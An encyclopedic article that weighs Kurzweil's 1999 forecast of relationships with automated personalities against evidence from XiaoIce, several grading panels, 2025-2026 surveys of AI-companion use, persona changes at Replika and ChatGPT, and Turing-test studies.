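# Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of relationships with automated personalities by 2019

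## How the forecast was graded around 2019

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 people would be "beginning to have relationships with automated personalities" as companions, teachers, caretakers and lovers. An automated personality is a computer program that presents itself as a person with a character of its own. People often retell the forecast as saying that such relationships would be common by 2019, which is a stronger claim than the sentence makes. The book also contains forecasts for other years, including 2009 and 2029.

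By the end of 2019, XiaoIce was one very large case for checking this prediction. Microsoft released this chatbot for open-ended conversation in China in May 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes how the company built it. All four authors worked at Microsoft, so this is a developer's account of its own product. They call XiaoIce the most popular social chatbot in the world. By their count, it ran under different names on more than 40 platforms in five countries (China, Japan, the United States, India and Indonesia).

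### What a grader could have found

Microsoft designed XiaoIce to be roughly what Kurzweil had described. The primary goal was an AI companion with which users form long-term emotional connections, and Zhou and colleagues distinguished it from assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa by this goal. XiaoIce also had a fixed character. For the version on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, the developers collected conversations from millions of people and labelled each person as having a "desired" persona or not, depending on whether the chats contained swearing, bullying and the like. Most of the "desired" people were young women, so the team wrote XiaoIce as an 18-year-old girl who was reliable, sympathetic and affectionate, with a good sense of humour.

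XiaoIce's developers measured success by conversation-turns per session, the average number of exchanges between user and chatbot in one sitting. Vague replies, such as asking the user to explain, can lengthen a single session but also drive people away, so the team averaged the measure over periods of one to six months. XiaoIce scored 23, which the developers say is higher than the scores for other chatbots and even for conversations between humans. People therefore talked to it at length, but the score doesn't measure whether they cared about it. The paper's best evidence on that question is a single user whose conversations the developers followed for about two months.

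In the first session he tried out the chatbot's functions and asked whether it was an AI, which it did not deny. Within two weeks, by session 6, he was talking about a Japanese manga he liked. By four weeks and session 20, he treated XiaoIce as a friend and asked it about his own life. At seven weeks, in session 42, he was talking to it almost every day, told it he had never had such a feeling before, and wanted it to go to sleep when he did. Two weeks later, by session 71, he preferred XiaoIce whenever he needed someone to talk to. Judging by the session numbers, he went from a conversation every two or three days at the start to about two a day at the end. In the last session he told XiaoIce that a woman had just turned him down, so he was still looking for a human partner while confiding in the chatbot.

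Microsoft chose this example, so it isn't evidence of how typical he was. It does show what a relationship with an automated personality looked like before 2019, and that a person could have one while fully aware that the personality was automated. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) reports that other users described a more positive outlook, a feeling of emotional support and a sense of belonging, but it again gives no count of these users.

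The figure of 660 million XiaoIce users is easy to misuse. Zhou and colleagues call them "active users" but add in brackets that they mean subscribed users. A subscription shows only that somebody once added the chatbot to an account, not that the person wrote to it in the past month, let alone regarded it as a friend. The developers say that XiaoIce established long-term relationships with "many" of its users but give no number.

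If one subscriber in a thousand had a bond like the one above, XiaoIce alone accounted for 660,000 relationships. If one in a hundred did, the total was 6.6 million, still less than half a percent of China's population. Nobody has shown that either share is right. Even the lower figure would be ample for the weak reading of the forecast, that some people had such relationships by 2019 and their number was growing, but the higher figure would still fall far short of the strong reading, that such relationships were common.

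There were cases outside China too. Akihiko Kondo held a wedding ceremony with a hologram character in Japan in 2018, and Replika, an app marketed for ongoing personal conversation with an artificial character, was already available. A ceremony like Kondo's is good evidence that such attachments existed, but it doesn't show how many people had them.

### A flat denial in May 2019

In May 2019 a blogger reviewed eleven of Kurzweil's forecasts for that year, quoted this one in full and wrote that it "isn't happening in 2019". The blogger's only support was a comparison with video games, in which a player can interact a little with an on-screen figure, for example by picking one of five text responses.

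A game character with a menu of replies is the wrong comparison, because XiaoIce had been holding free-form conversations for five years by then, and Microsoft had designed it for companionship. The blogger may not have come across XiaoIce, whose main audience was in China, but the denial was about people in general, so one well-documented user is enough to refute it. A claim that such relationships were not ordinary, at least in the United States, would have been much easier to defend.

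In the same post, the blogger makes a stronger case against a neighbouring forecast, that most learning would take place through simulated teachers. The blogger objected that nobody could download a history teacher and talk to it as they would to a human. This also counts against part of the prediction about automated personalities, since Kurzweil listed teachers among the roles they would fill. XiaoIce had more than 230 skills, but the ones its developers mention, which include answering questions, recommending restaurants, comforting and storytelling, are much closer to a companion's than a teacher's.

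### The volunteer panel of 2020

In the spring of 2020, Stuart Armstrong organised a far more systematic grading of the 2019 forecasts. His earlier *Assessing Kurzweil* had found the forecasts for 2009 roughly evenly divided between right and wrong, which he thought pretty good for predictions made ten years ahead. For 2019 he broke the book's text into 105 statements and asked for volunteers to judge them. Forty-six people signed up with a valid email address, and 34 sent back answers. They made 3,078 judgements in total, an average of 91 per person, and 24 of them judged every statement.

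Each assessor received the statements in random order and rated each one from 1 (had plainly come true) to 5 (plainly had not). Assessors gave a 2 if they leaned towards true, a 3 if they could not decide, and a 4 if they leaned towards false.

Armstrong told the assessors to judge only accuracy, with no credit for boldness and no penalty for triviality. A statement counted as true only if it was true in 2019, so he asked them to ignore the pandemic, which had just moved much teaching and many meetings online. Where Kurzweil's wording was ambiguous, they were to use their intuitive understanding of it.

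Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did much worse than his predictions for 2009. About 50 percent of the judgements were "false" and another 15 percent were "weakly false". "True" and "weakly true" each made up about 12 percent, and "cannot decide" made up about 10 percent.

The panel was unanimous on only five statements, all about virtual reality, and judged all five false. They concerned three-dimensional phone calls, projected people who could be mistaken for physically present ones, and a convincing artificial environment for the sense of touch. One of them resembles the part of the forecast about automated personalities that mentions "lovers". According to that statement, these technologies would become popular for sexual interactions with "other human partners or simulated partners". This required touch hardware that did not exist, and the practice had to be popular. Someone could fall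 in love with a chatbot through text messages without making the statement true, so its failure does not make the forecast about automated personalities false.

Armstrong released a table with the mean score, the spread and the share of "cannot decide" answers for every statement, but his discussion of the results covers only about ten of them, and the one on automated personalities is not included. Its score is therefore unknown here, and the panel's overall harshness is a poor guide to it because the 105 statements ranged from carbon nanotube circuits to the persistence of an underclass. The prediction about automated personalities is a software forecast, and one commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, who skimmed the 2019 list in 2020, thought Kurzweil's software forecasts had held up much better than those on hardware and biology, where he had overestimated change.

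If the sentence was one of the 105, the results Armstrong discussed set two limits on how it was graded. At least one assessor must have rated it better than a plain "false", since it was not among the five unanimous failures. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far individual answers lie from the average, was at most 1.7, the highest for any statement.

Even the mean would be hard to interpret without the standard deviation. Suppose half of a panel takes the weak reading and answers 1, while the other half takes the strong reading and answers 5. The mean is 3, the same as if everyone had answered "cannot decide", even though every panelist was certain and they may all have agreed about the state of the world. The standard deviation is 2 for the split panel, since every answer lies two points from the mean, and 0 for the undecided one.

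More generally, if a share *p* of the panel answers 1 and everyone else answers 5, then

mean = 5 − 4*p*

standard deviation = 4√(*p*(1 − *p*))

The maximum standard deviation of 1.7 rules out an even split between 1 and 5 on any of Armstrong's statements, but not a lopsided one. If a quarter of the assessors answered 1 and three quarters answered 5, the mean would be 4 and the standard deviation about 1.7. Someone reading only the averages would conclude that the panel found the forecast weakly false, even though no assessor had given that answer.

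Words of degree did divide the panel. The assessors disagreed most about the statement that computation was everywhere, so that a student's not having a computer was "rarely an issue". Armstrong suspected that they differed over what counts as "everywhere" and "rarely". The phrase "beginning to have relationships" is at least as open to interpretation, and his instructions left each assessor to interpret it alone, which was sensible for a list of 105 items.

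### Is the forecast too loose to fail?

In 2010, before any of these gradings, the science journalist John Rennie had already argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* that most of Kurzweil's predictions come with so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable".

Rennie's best example was Kurzweil's statement, in a 2005 talk, that computers would disappear by 2010. This was literally false. It was true in the loose sense that phones and other small devices would do the work of computers, but smartphones and pocket computers were on sale well before 2005, so on that reading the statement described the present and deserves no credit as a forecast.

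The weak reading of the 1999 sentence should have to pass the same test. Programs that imitate human conversation go back to Eliza in 1966, and if one person's fondness for such a program were enough, the forecast might have been true on the day the book came out. But Zhou and colleagues point out that those early systems mostly ran on hand-written rules and worked well only within narrow limits. The word "beginning" also implies a change between 1999 and 2019, with new relationships forming in growing numbers. XiaoIce's spread after 2014 is evidence of such a change. If no product of this kind had found an audience by 2019, the forecast would have failed even on its mildest reading. That reading was still easy to satisfy, and Rennie could fairly say that the forecast deserves little credit for it.

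Kurzweil (2010) defended his record against critics of this sort in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. He was not answering Rennie, who noted that the full review was still unreleased when he wrote. Grading his own predictions, Kurzweil counted 147 for 2009 in the book and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups together made up 86 percent. In a summary from within the previous year, which Rennie reproduced, Kurzweil had counted 108 predictions in the same book and judged only 3 of them partially correct, for a success rate of about 94 percent.

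Kurzweil defended his forecasts with three main arguments. The first was that critics picked out a handful of misses and ignored the rest. The second was that they misread his words, for instance by treating a claim that something would exist as a claim that it would be common. He wrote that his prediction about displays built into eyeglasses "did not say that all displays would be this way", or even that they would be common. The third was that he had made his forecasts by decade, so one that came true a year or two late was still essentially correct.

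Several of the forecasts he graded are close relatives of the one for 2019, in subject or in grammar.

| Forecast | Kurzweil's grade | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2009: spoken-language interfaces are ubiquitous, and buying or booking through an animated personality is like a video call with a person | Partially correct | The capabilities existed but were not ubiquitous |
| 2009: intelligent assistants with animated personalities routinely answer questions and conduct transactions | Partially correct | No single assistant combined all the elements, though Siri came close |
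| 2010: virtual personalities help with information, chores and transactions | Partially correct | Such personalities were experimental and not in common use |
| 2009: virtual partners are popular as sexual entertainment but more game-like than real | Correct | Virtual sex was popular in the online world Second Life, and Japan had a large market in erotic games |
| 2009: cables are disappearing | Correct | The forecast did not say that they had already gone |

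Kurzweil graded his forecasts consistently. He marked himself down when the wording required simulated personalities to be ubiquitous or routine, as in the first two rows, which are the forecasts about business transactions that most directly precede the one for 2019. When the wording described a process under way, as with the cables, he asked only whether it had started. "Are beginning to have relationships" also describes a process under way, so by the same standard it needs only the weak reading, that such relationships had started.

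Rennie thought the rule self-serving. In IEEE Spectrum, he objected that Kurzweil complained of "myopic" readings of his words and then mounted "lawyerly defenses" based on their precise wording. That criticism is fair for some of the grades, but in this area the evidence is as much a problem as the wording. Kurzweil's leading example of virtual partners was Second Life, where the avatars are operated by people and so are not automated personalities. He even warned that one can never be sure who the other avatars really are. The Japanese games, whose partners are simulated, were a much better example.

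Outside graders offer little help in checking Kurzweil on this point. One found the 2009 description of animated personalities a near-perfect match for Siri, apart from the visible face, and rated it somewhat true, which is close to Kurzweil's own grade. But the Youtopia assessment, which was done by volunteers, left out the statement that language interfaces are frequently combined with animated personalities. *Assessing Kurzweil* notes the omission without giving a reason.

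The graders also differed over how late a forecast could come true and still count. Armstrong allowed the 2009 forecasts two extra years but held the later set to 2019. Kurzweil was more lenient with his own forecasts. He had bet that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by conversation. He conceded that he would lose the money if it happened in 2033, but said his vision of the future would still be "essentially correct". The forecast about relationships needs no extra time on the weak reading, because XiaoIce arrived five years early. It does on the strong reading, and how much depends on what people did with chatbots after 2019.

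## How many people now have relationships with AI companions

In February 2026, 4 percent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they used chatbots for companionship. Three months later, researchers at Elon University classified 27 percent of the country's adult internet users as "AI companion users". Most of the difference comes from what each team counted, so whether such relationships are common, as the strong reading of Kurzweil's forecast requires, depends on how much attachment counts as a relationship.

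### Companion apps after 2019

Older chatbots relied largely on scripts and stored replies. Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* includes a recollection of Dr. Sbaitso, an early-1990s program that answered most remarks with "Why do you feel that way?" XiaoIce was far more fluent, but many of its replies still came from stored human conversations.

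A large language model, an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, composes a new reply each time, so it can respond to remarks that nobody anticipated. Companion products add a persona and a memory. The persona is a written description of a character, which the software places before the conversation so that the model answers in that character's voice. The model itself retains nothing between conversations, so the software saves facts from earlier chats and inserts them into later ones.

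Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, said in August 2024 that the app had passed 30 million users, about three times the figure for early 2023. That figure counts sign-ups, so it has the same weakness as XiaoIce's 660 million. Character.AI, which opened to the public in 2022 and lets people chat with characters that other users have written, is a rare case where sign-ups can be compared with actual use, because the company had to disclose details of its business when it filed for bankruptcy. It announced the filing in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), and its chief executive then gave the court a sworn account.

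Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* that Character.ai told a court it had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of 120 minutes a day on the app. According to another filing, the app had about 163 million past and current users, so only about 7 percent of them were active in a given month. The chief executive did not say whether he had measured the 120-minute average before or after the company barred under-18s from open-ended chat.

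Character.AI's audience may have been shrinking, since the company had claimed about 20 million monthly users in 2025. But its bankruptcy is poor evidence that people lost interest in companions. Monthly subscription revenue rose from $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026, while computing costs and lawsuits pushed the company into heavy losses. In December it announced a buyer for the platform at a price of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026).

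*Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) puts traffic to companion sites at 1.1 to 2.2 billion visits a month worldwide, but concludes that general-purpose chatbots still account for most one-sided relationships with AI. The Elon researchers found the same pattern among the people they classed as companion users, of whom 83 percent had used ChatGPT in the past six months and only 8 percent had used Character.AI. Counting the users of companion apps would therefore miss most people who have relationships with AI, and only surveys can reach them.

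### What adults report

Pew has the most careful figures for adults. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 people chosen to represent all US adults. Forty-nine percent used chatbots, and the researchers asked those users separately whether they ever used them "for companionship" and "for emotional support or advice". As shares of all adults, 4 percent (roughly 11 million people) said yes to companionship and 10 percent to support or advice.

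Elon's net was much wider. For Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the polling firm YouGov questioned a sample of 4,031 adult internet users in May 2026. Those who used large language models saw a list of seven purposes:

- amusing or entertaining themselves
- sharing thoughts and experiences
- getting advice on personal matters
- finding companionship when lonely
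- discussing their feelings
- role-playing situations they might face
- romantic chat

The researchers counted a person as a companion user if he or she reported even one of these uses within the previous half-year. Someone who had only asked ChatGPT for a joke would qualify. Entertainment was by far the most common use, reported by 66 percent of the group. The researchers acknowledge that some of these people may just be playing with a novelty.

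They then questioned 1,000 companion users in detail, so stricter definitions can be applied to the same people. The table's last column is each share of companion users multiplied by 27 percent, which gives a share of all adult internet users.

| Definition | Share of companion users | Share of US adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI for any of the seven purposes in six months | 100% | 27% |
| Also uses chatbots at least a few times a week, for any purpose | 73% | 20% |
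| Feels emotionally connected to at least one AI tool | 36% | 10% |
| Considers the chatbot a friend | 31% | 8% |
| Would miss talking to it about personal matters "a lot" | 24% | 6% |
| Turned to it for companionship when lonely | 20% | 5% |
| Used it for romantic chat | 9% | 2% |

On the first definition, more than a quarter of adults online have an AI companion, which most people would call common. If a relationship requires the user to see the chatbot as a friend, the share is about one in twelve. That is not rare, but most Americans would not expect a given neighbour to have such a friendship. Romantic chat is unusual by any ordinary standard. The second row gives only an upper limit on regular companionship, because a person may use a chatbot for work every day but confide in it twice a year.

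The two surveys' results are also similar when the definitions are narrow. In Elon's survey, 5 percent sought company when lonely, and in Pew's, 4 percent used chatbots for companionship.

Elon's figures may be a little high. In a separate Elon poll that ended the day the companion survey began, 65 percent of US adults said they had used a large language model in the past week (Rainie and Anderson, 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril*). Three months earlier, Pew had found that only 49 percent ever used a chatbot. Growth in use can hardly explain that gap, so Elon's polls probably either reach more AI users or prompt people to count more products.

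The British figures fall between the two American ones. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, asked 2,028 people how often they used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction. A third had done so in the past year, 8 percent did so every week and 4 percent every day. The question combined support with companionship, so even the daily users may not have thought of the AI as a companion.

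### What teenagers and young adults report

The most quoted figure is that 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion at least once. It comes from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on technology, which surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. About half of them were regular users, meaning they used one at least a few times a month. The nonprofit's press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), called using AI companions "mainstream teen behavior".

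Pew surveyed the same age group that autumn and got far lower numbers. McClain, Anderson and colleagues found that 16 percent of teenagers had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12 percent for emotional support or advice.

The surveys' wording could account for the drop from 72 percent to 16 between May and October 2025, but no event in those months could. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) gave respondents a definition that covered chatting about "your day, interests, or anything on your mind" and role-playing with fictional characters. It included general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT when people used them as companions, and excluded homework helpers. A teenager who had once teased ChatGPT might reasonably have said yes. Michael Robb, who led the research, wondered in an interview with Education Week (2025) whether some teenagers had confused companions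 with ordinary chatbots, but he still thought that a lot of them were using companions.

The most useful figure from the Common Sense survey is therefore the share of teenagers who had used companions for social interaction or relationships, which was about a third. That is still twice Pew's share for casual conversation, and the true figure for American teenagers is probably between the two.

International surveys from 2026 also found rates of about a third. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 33 percent had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, found that more than a third of young people in 11 countries said they had an AI companion (Crossmap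 News, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*, 2026).

"Used AI as a companion" and "have an AI companion" are different claims, but journalists easily conflate them. Gault opens by reporting that 33 percent "said they had an AI companion" and only later gives the weaker claim. People retelling Kurzweil's forecast have exaggerated it in much the same way.

### What the usage logs add

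Studies of what people type to chatbots help check surveys, which depend on memory and candour. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI economists and academic co-authors, used software to sort a large sample of adults' messages by topic. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9 percent of messages, and games and role-play another 0.4 percent. Anthropic's 2025 study of emotional conversations with its chatbot Claude had similar results. About 2.9 percent of conversations involved emotional support, advice or companionship, and companionship and role-play together made up less than half a percent.

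These numbers look like a rebuttal of the surveys, but they measure shares of messages or conversations, while a survey measures a share of people. The two are connected as follows:

share of users = share of messages × (average messages per user ÷ personal messages per person who sends any)

In July 2025 about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week, or 26 each. By OpenAI's figure, 1.9 percent of those messages, or about 340 million, concerned relationships or personal reflection. They could have come from 68 million people sending five each, which is about a tenth of all users, or from 7 million people sending 50 each, which is about 1 percent. ChatGPT has grown since then, and its app reached a billion monthly users in 2026, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026), so 1 percent of them is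 now 10 million people.

Sorting messages by topic also misses some companionship. The XiaoIce user whose friendship with the chatbot Microsoft documented spent an early session discussing a manga, which a classifier would label as entertainment. The count would also miss adults who talk to ChatGPT about football because they are lonely. Both companies sell their chatbots mainly as assistants, and their logs exclude Replika and Character.AI, which are built for companionship. The logs still show that most people use general-purpose chatbots mostly for other things.

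### Companions

Kurzweil named four roles for automated personalities: companions, teachers, caretakers and lovers. The evidence is strongest for companions. Among Elon's companion users, 31 percent called the chatbot a friend, and another 15 percent said the relationship was "more complicated than that". Thirty-nine percent had told it things they would not tell other people, and 19 percent had named it. In written answers, some described a best friend or "my little robot buddy", but more insisted that AI was just a tool, and one found the idea of anything personal with it "abhorrent".

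Few people seem to prefer these friendships to human ones. Of the companion users in Elon's survey, 59 percent would rather talk to friends and family, and 11 percent would rather talk to AI. In most countries in Gallup's study, young people were more likely to rate the quality of their AI companionship as medium than as high or low. Ratings varied widely by country. Almost half of the Australians with AI companions rated the relationship as high in quality, compared with 12 percent of the Poles.

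Some evidence doesn't depend on asking people about their feelings. During Character.AI outages, the UK AI Security Institute saw spikes of negative posts in a Reddit community of the service's users, some of whom described symptoms of withdrawal. People complain when any service goes down, but they seldom describe withdrawal. The posts can't show how many users feel this way, because those who post in a fan community are likely to be among the most attached.

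### Lovers

Estimates of romantic use vary the most. The Institute for Family Studies' *Counterfeit Connections* reports that the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University found in 2025 that 19 percent of US adults had chatted with an AI system meant to simulate a romantic partner. The Institute for Family Studies' *Nearly a third of Americans have had a ‘romantic relationship’* (2025) describes another poll from that year, which found a higher share. In that poll, 54 percent had some sort of relationship with AI, including those who treated it as a work colleague.

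In 2026, the Wheatley researchers reported another survey in the Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Soulmates*. Among Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married, 15 percent regularly interacted with a chatbot that simulated a committed romantic partner. The researchers compare this with a Gallup survey in which 10 percent of people aged 18 to 28 interacted with an AI girlfriend or boyfriend at least once a month.

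These numbers are hard to reconcile with Pew Research Center's. *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that only 7 percent of adults under 30 used chatbots for companionship of any kind. Some people may consider erotic role-play entertainment and so have answered no to Pew. Sampling probably also contributes to the gap. The Wheatley team filled demographic quotas from an online survey, and surveys of people who volunteer for online panels tend to overstate rare behaviour, especially among the young. When Pew asked such a sample whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, 12 percent of the under-30s said yes. Careless answers like these could account for much of a 15 percent result.

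Elon's estimate of 2 percent of adults online is more cautious, and also comes from an online panel. Even that would mean several million Americans had used a chatbot for romantic chat within six months, though such chat isn't necessarily a relationship.

In the Wheatley survey, 69 percent of the regular users said it was at least somewhat important that their human partner not learn the full extent of their use of AI companions. That suggests they saw it as more than a game, although people who were embarrassed about sexual content would give the same answer.

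The institute, which promotes marriage, objects to calling any of this a relationship. In Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates*, one of the institute's researchers argues that such interactions "can never be genuinely relational" because the AI doesn't reciprocate. If that is right, Kurzweil's forecast is wrong no matter how many people take part. But people ordinarily speak of one-sided relationships, and Kurzweil was predicting what humans would do. The objection applies more strongly to "lovers", which usually implies love on both sides, than to "companions".

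### Teachers

Far more young people learn from chatbots than fall in love with them. McClain and colleagues found that 54 percent of American teenagers had used one for help with schoolwork. One in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, according to *A top reason teens are using AI chatbots is homework help*, a post by the California School Boards Association. In OpenAI's logs, requests for tutoring or teaching made up about 10 percent of messages, five times the share for relationships and personal reflection.

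None of this shows that pupils form a bond with an automated teacher. They typically ask a general-purpose chatbot to explain a problem or help with research, and it has no lasting character or shared history of lessons with them. One of Elon's respondents came closer to what Kurzweil described, calling AI an always available assistant and "a professorial consultant". The researchers filed that answer under "More Than A Tool, Less Than A Friend". AI has become common in the teaching role, but mainly as software that people use, and there is little evidence that they form relationships with it.

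### Caretakers

The caretaker role has spread least in the care of old or sick people, the sense Kurzweil's word most naturally suggests. New York State's Office for the Aging announced in 2022 that it would place ElliQ, a tabletop robot that starts conversations and reminds its owner to take medicine, with more than 800 residents. Users can grow fond of it, but programmes of that size reach a tiny part of the older population. Few older people use chatbots for such support either. In Pew's survey, only 1 percent of people aged 65 and over used them for companionship and 2 percent for emotional support or advice.

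The numbers are higher if caretaking includes mental health support. Besides the 10 percent of all adults who turn to chatbots for emotional support or advice, 20 percent use them for medical advice. Surgo Health, a research company, found that 12 percent of young Americans with mental health struggles used generative AI for support. Whether this amounts to a relationship varies from person to person. One of Elon's respondents described AI as a place to vent suicidal feelings without fear of judgment, but added, "I don’t feel a relationship with it." Another, isolated by poor health, relied on it to meet social needs.

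### Laws and age limits

New York and California now have laws specifically for companion chatbots. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, imposes similar duties and adds extra protection for minors. It defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations, in terms close to Kurzweil's own.

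Common Sense Media recommends that nobody under 18 use AI companions, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*. Common Sense Media also backed a California bill to ban them for minors, which the governor vetoed in October 2025. Character.AI began barring under-18s from open-ended chat that month.

Laws are a rough guide to how common AI companions are, since a few deaths can move a legislature as much as millions of users can. Lawsuits over teenagers' suicides did much to bring about these rules. But many young people are involved. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general tried to block Character.AI from selling its user data, which they said included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors.

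## Which details held up and how the forecast has been reread

Kurzweil also predicted that automated personalities in 2019 would surpass humans in having very reliable memories and, if desired, predictable and programmable characters, but that people would not yet regard them as equal to humans in subtlety. He expected users to interact with them through displays in glasses or contact lenses and through equipment that simulated touch. Companion products on sale since 2023 match some of these details much better than others.

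### Reliable memory

A computer can store every word of a conversation for years without error, which is probably what Kurzweil had in mind. But a large language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so a companion's software can add only a few saved facts to the model's input before each reply. If the software leaves out the name of the user's sister, the model can't use it, even though the name is still on the company's server. The model may also make up a name instead of indicating that the name is missing.

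Companies have improved their chatbots' memory. Replika shows users an editable list of remembered facts. OpenAI gave ChatGPT saved memories in 2024 and let it draw more generally on a user's past conversations in 2025. These products store far more than a human friend would remember, but they can still lose details a friend would never forget.

Remembering facts about a person is also a separate skill from sounding like someone familiar. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier project that tried to imitate a volunteer from a decade of private messages. Looking up old messages worked better for reproducing the volunteer's opinions and preferences, while further training the model on them worked better for everyday chat style.

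### A programmable character

Kurzweil's prediction of programmable characters has held up best. Replika's subscribers can choose whether their companion is a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor, and users can pay to change its personality and appearance. People can also create a character in a general-purpose chatbot by describing it in a paragraph of plain English.

People can even model a character on a real person. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system that imitated one of the paper's authors, using ten years of the author's messages, and tested it on 20 of the author's friends and colleagues. Each chatted for up to ten minutes with two anonymous partners and tried to pick out the author. The researchers set the topics, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and banned questions that only the author could answer.

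When the real author competed against the system, the friends chose correctly in 13 of 20 rounds. In another 10 rounds, the system and a friend both imitated the author, and the judges preferred the system in 7. Neither result differs reliably from guessing, and with so few rounds only a very large difference would have shown up.

Predicting what a person thinks is harder. Wellyanto and colleagues cite 19 studies in which other researchers built digital "twins" of people from more than 500 survey answers each. The twins' answers to new questions had a correlation of only 0.20 with the real people's answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

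### When the company changes the character

Users can program a companion, but the company that runs it can too, which makes the character much less predictable. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted back now answered "let's change the subject". In late March the company let people who had joined before February switch back to the old version.

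De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, used this episode to study how attached users were. They collected 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit and used software to classify their emotional tone. Users posted roughly 23 negative and 24 positive messages a day before the change, and roughly 141 negative and 60 positive ones a day afterwards.

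The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points. It had fallen slightly over the same weeks of 2022 and also fell around another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor a general dislike of updates explains the rise. The comparison is good evidence that the change caused the outcry, but weaker evidence about the average user's mental health, because upset people are more likely to post.

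The same researchers surveyed 101 Replika users from Reddit, who felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though less close than to a close family member. In a second survey, 120 users imagined losing various things for ever and rated how much they would mourn each on a 100-point scale. Replika averaged 64, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. Both samples came from fan communities, and De Freitas and colleagues don't claim that the samples represent the general population.

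Users reacted similarly to a change in ChatGPT, which OpenAI had not designed mainly for companionship. In August 2025 the company made GPT-5 the default model and removed GPT-4o for most users. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days as an option for paying users.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of how many ChatGPT users felt this way. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers roughly 57,000 posts, nearly a tenth of which concerned users' rights and the governance of AI,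 including how far a provider may change a model that people rely on.

OpenAI ended outside developers' access to GPT-4o in February 2026, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). Users had called the newer models "cold" and "soulless", a complaint the study's title contradicts.

A companion's good memory doesn't protect users from this kind of loss. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) draws on earlier research to argue that users may not see a companion as the same one even if the service keeps running and the data is intact. After the Replika change, some users still had their accounts and companions but felt they were dealing with someone else. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that users who thought they could reverse the loss kept trying to restore the old character, while those who thought it was permanent tended to reflect on the relationship and move on.

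### Less subtle than a human

In 1999 Kurzweil allowed for disagreement about whether automated personalities would match human subtlety. That was a safe prediction, but the disagreement has since become much more serious.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In each game, a judge exchanged text messages with a human and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the human. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human, which would be 50 percent if they were guessing.

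| System | Prolific participants | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 76% | 69% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with a persona | 65% | 45% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without a persona | 47% | 26% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 42% | 28% |
| Eliza, the 1966 program | 27% | 18% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 25% | 17% |

GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the actual humans did when it was given the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who liked internet culture, didn't know much about the world and mostly replied in fewer than five words. A reserved teenager gives a judge little to examine, and the median game had only eight messages. Jones and Bergen reply that such tricks can't fully explain the result, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. Judges also paid attention to personality, asking about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in half of the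 games and testing knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent.

The results show that a model can pass as a person in a brief text chat, but not that it can keep up a character for months, as a companion must. Kurzweil's bet on the Turing test requires two-hour interviews with each candidate.

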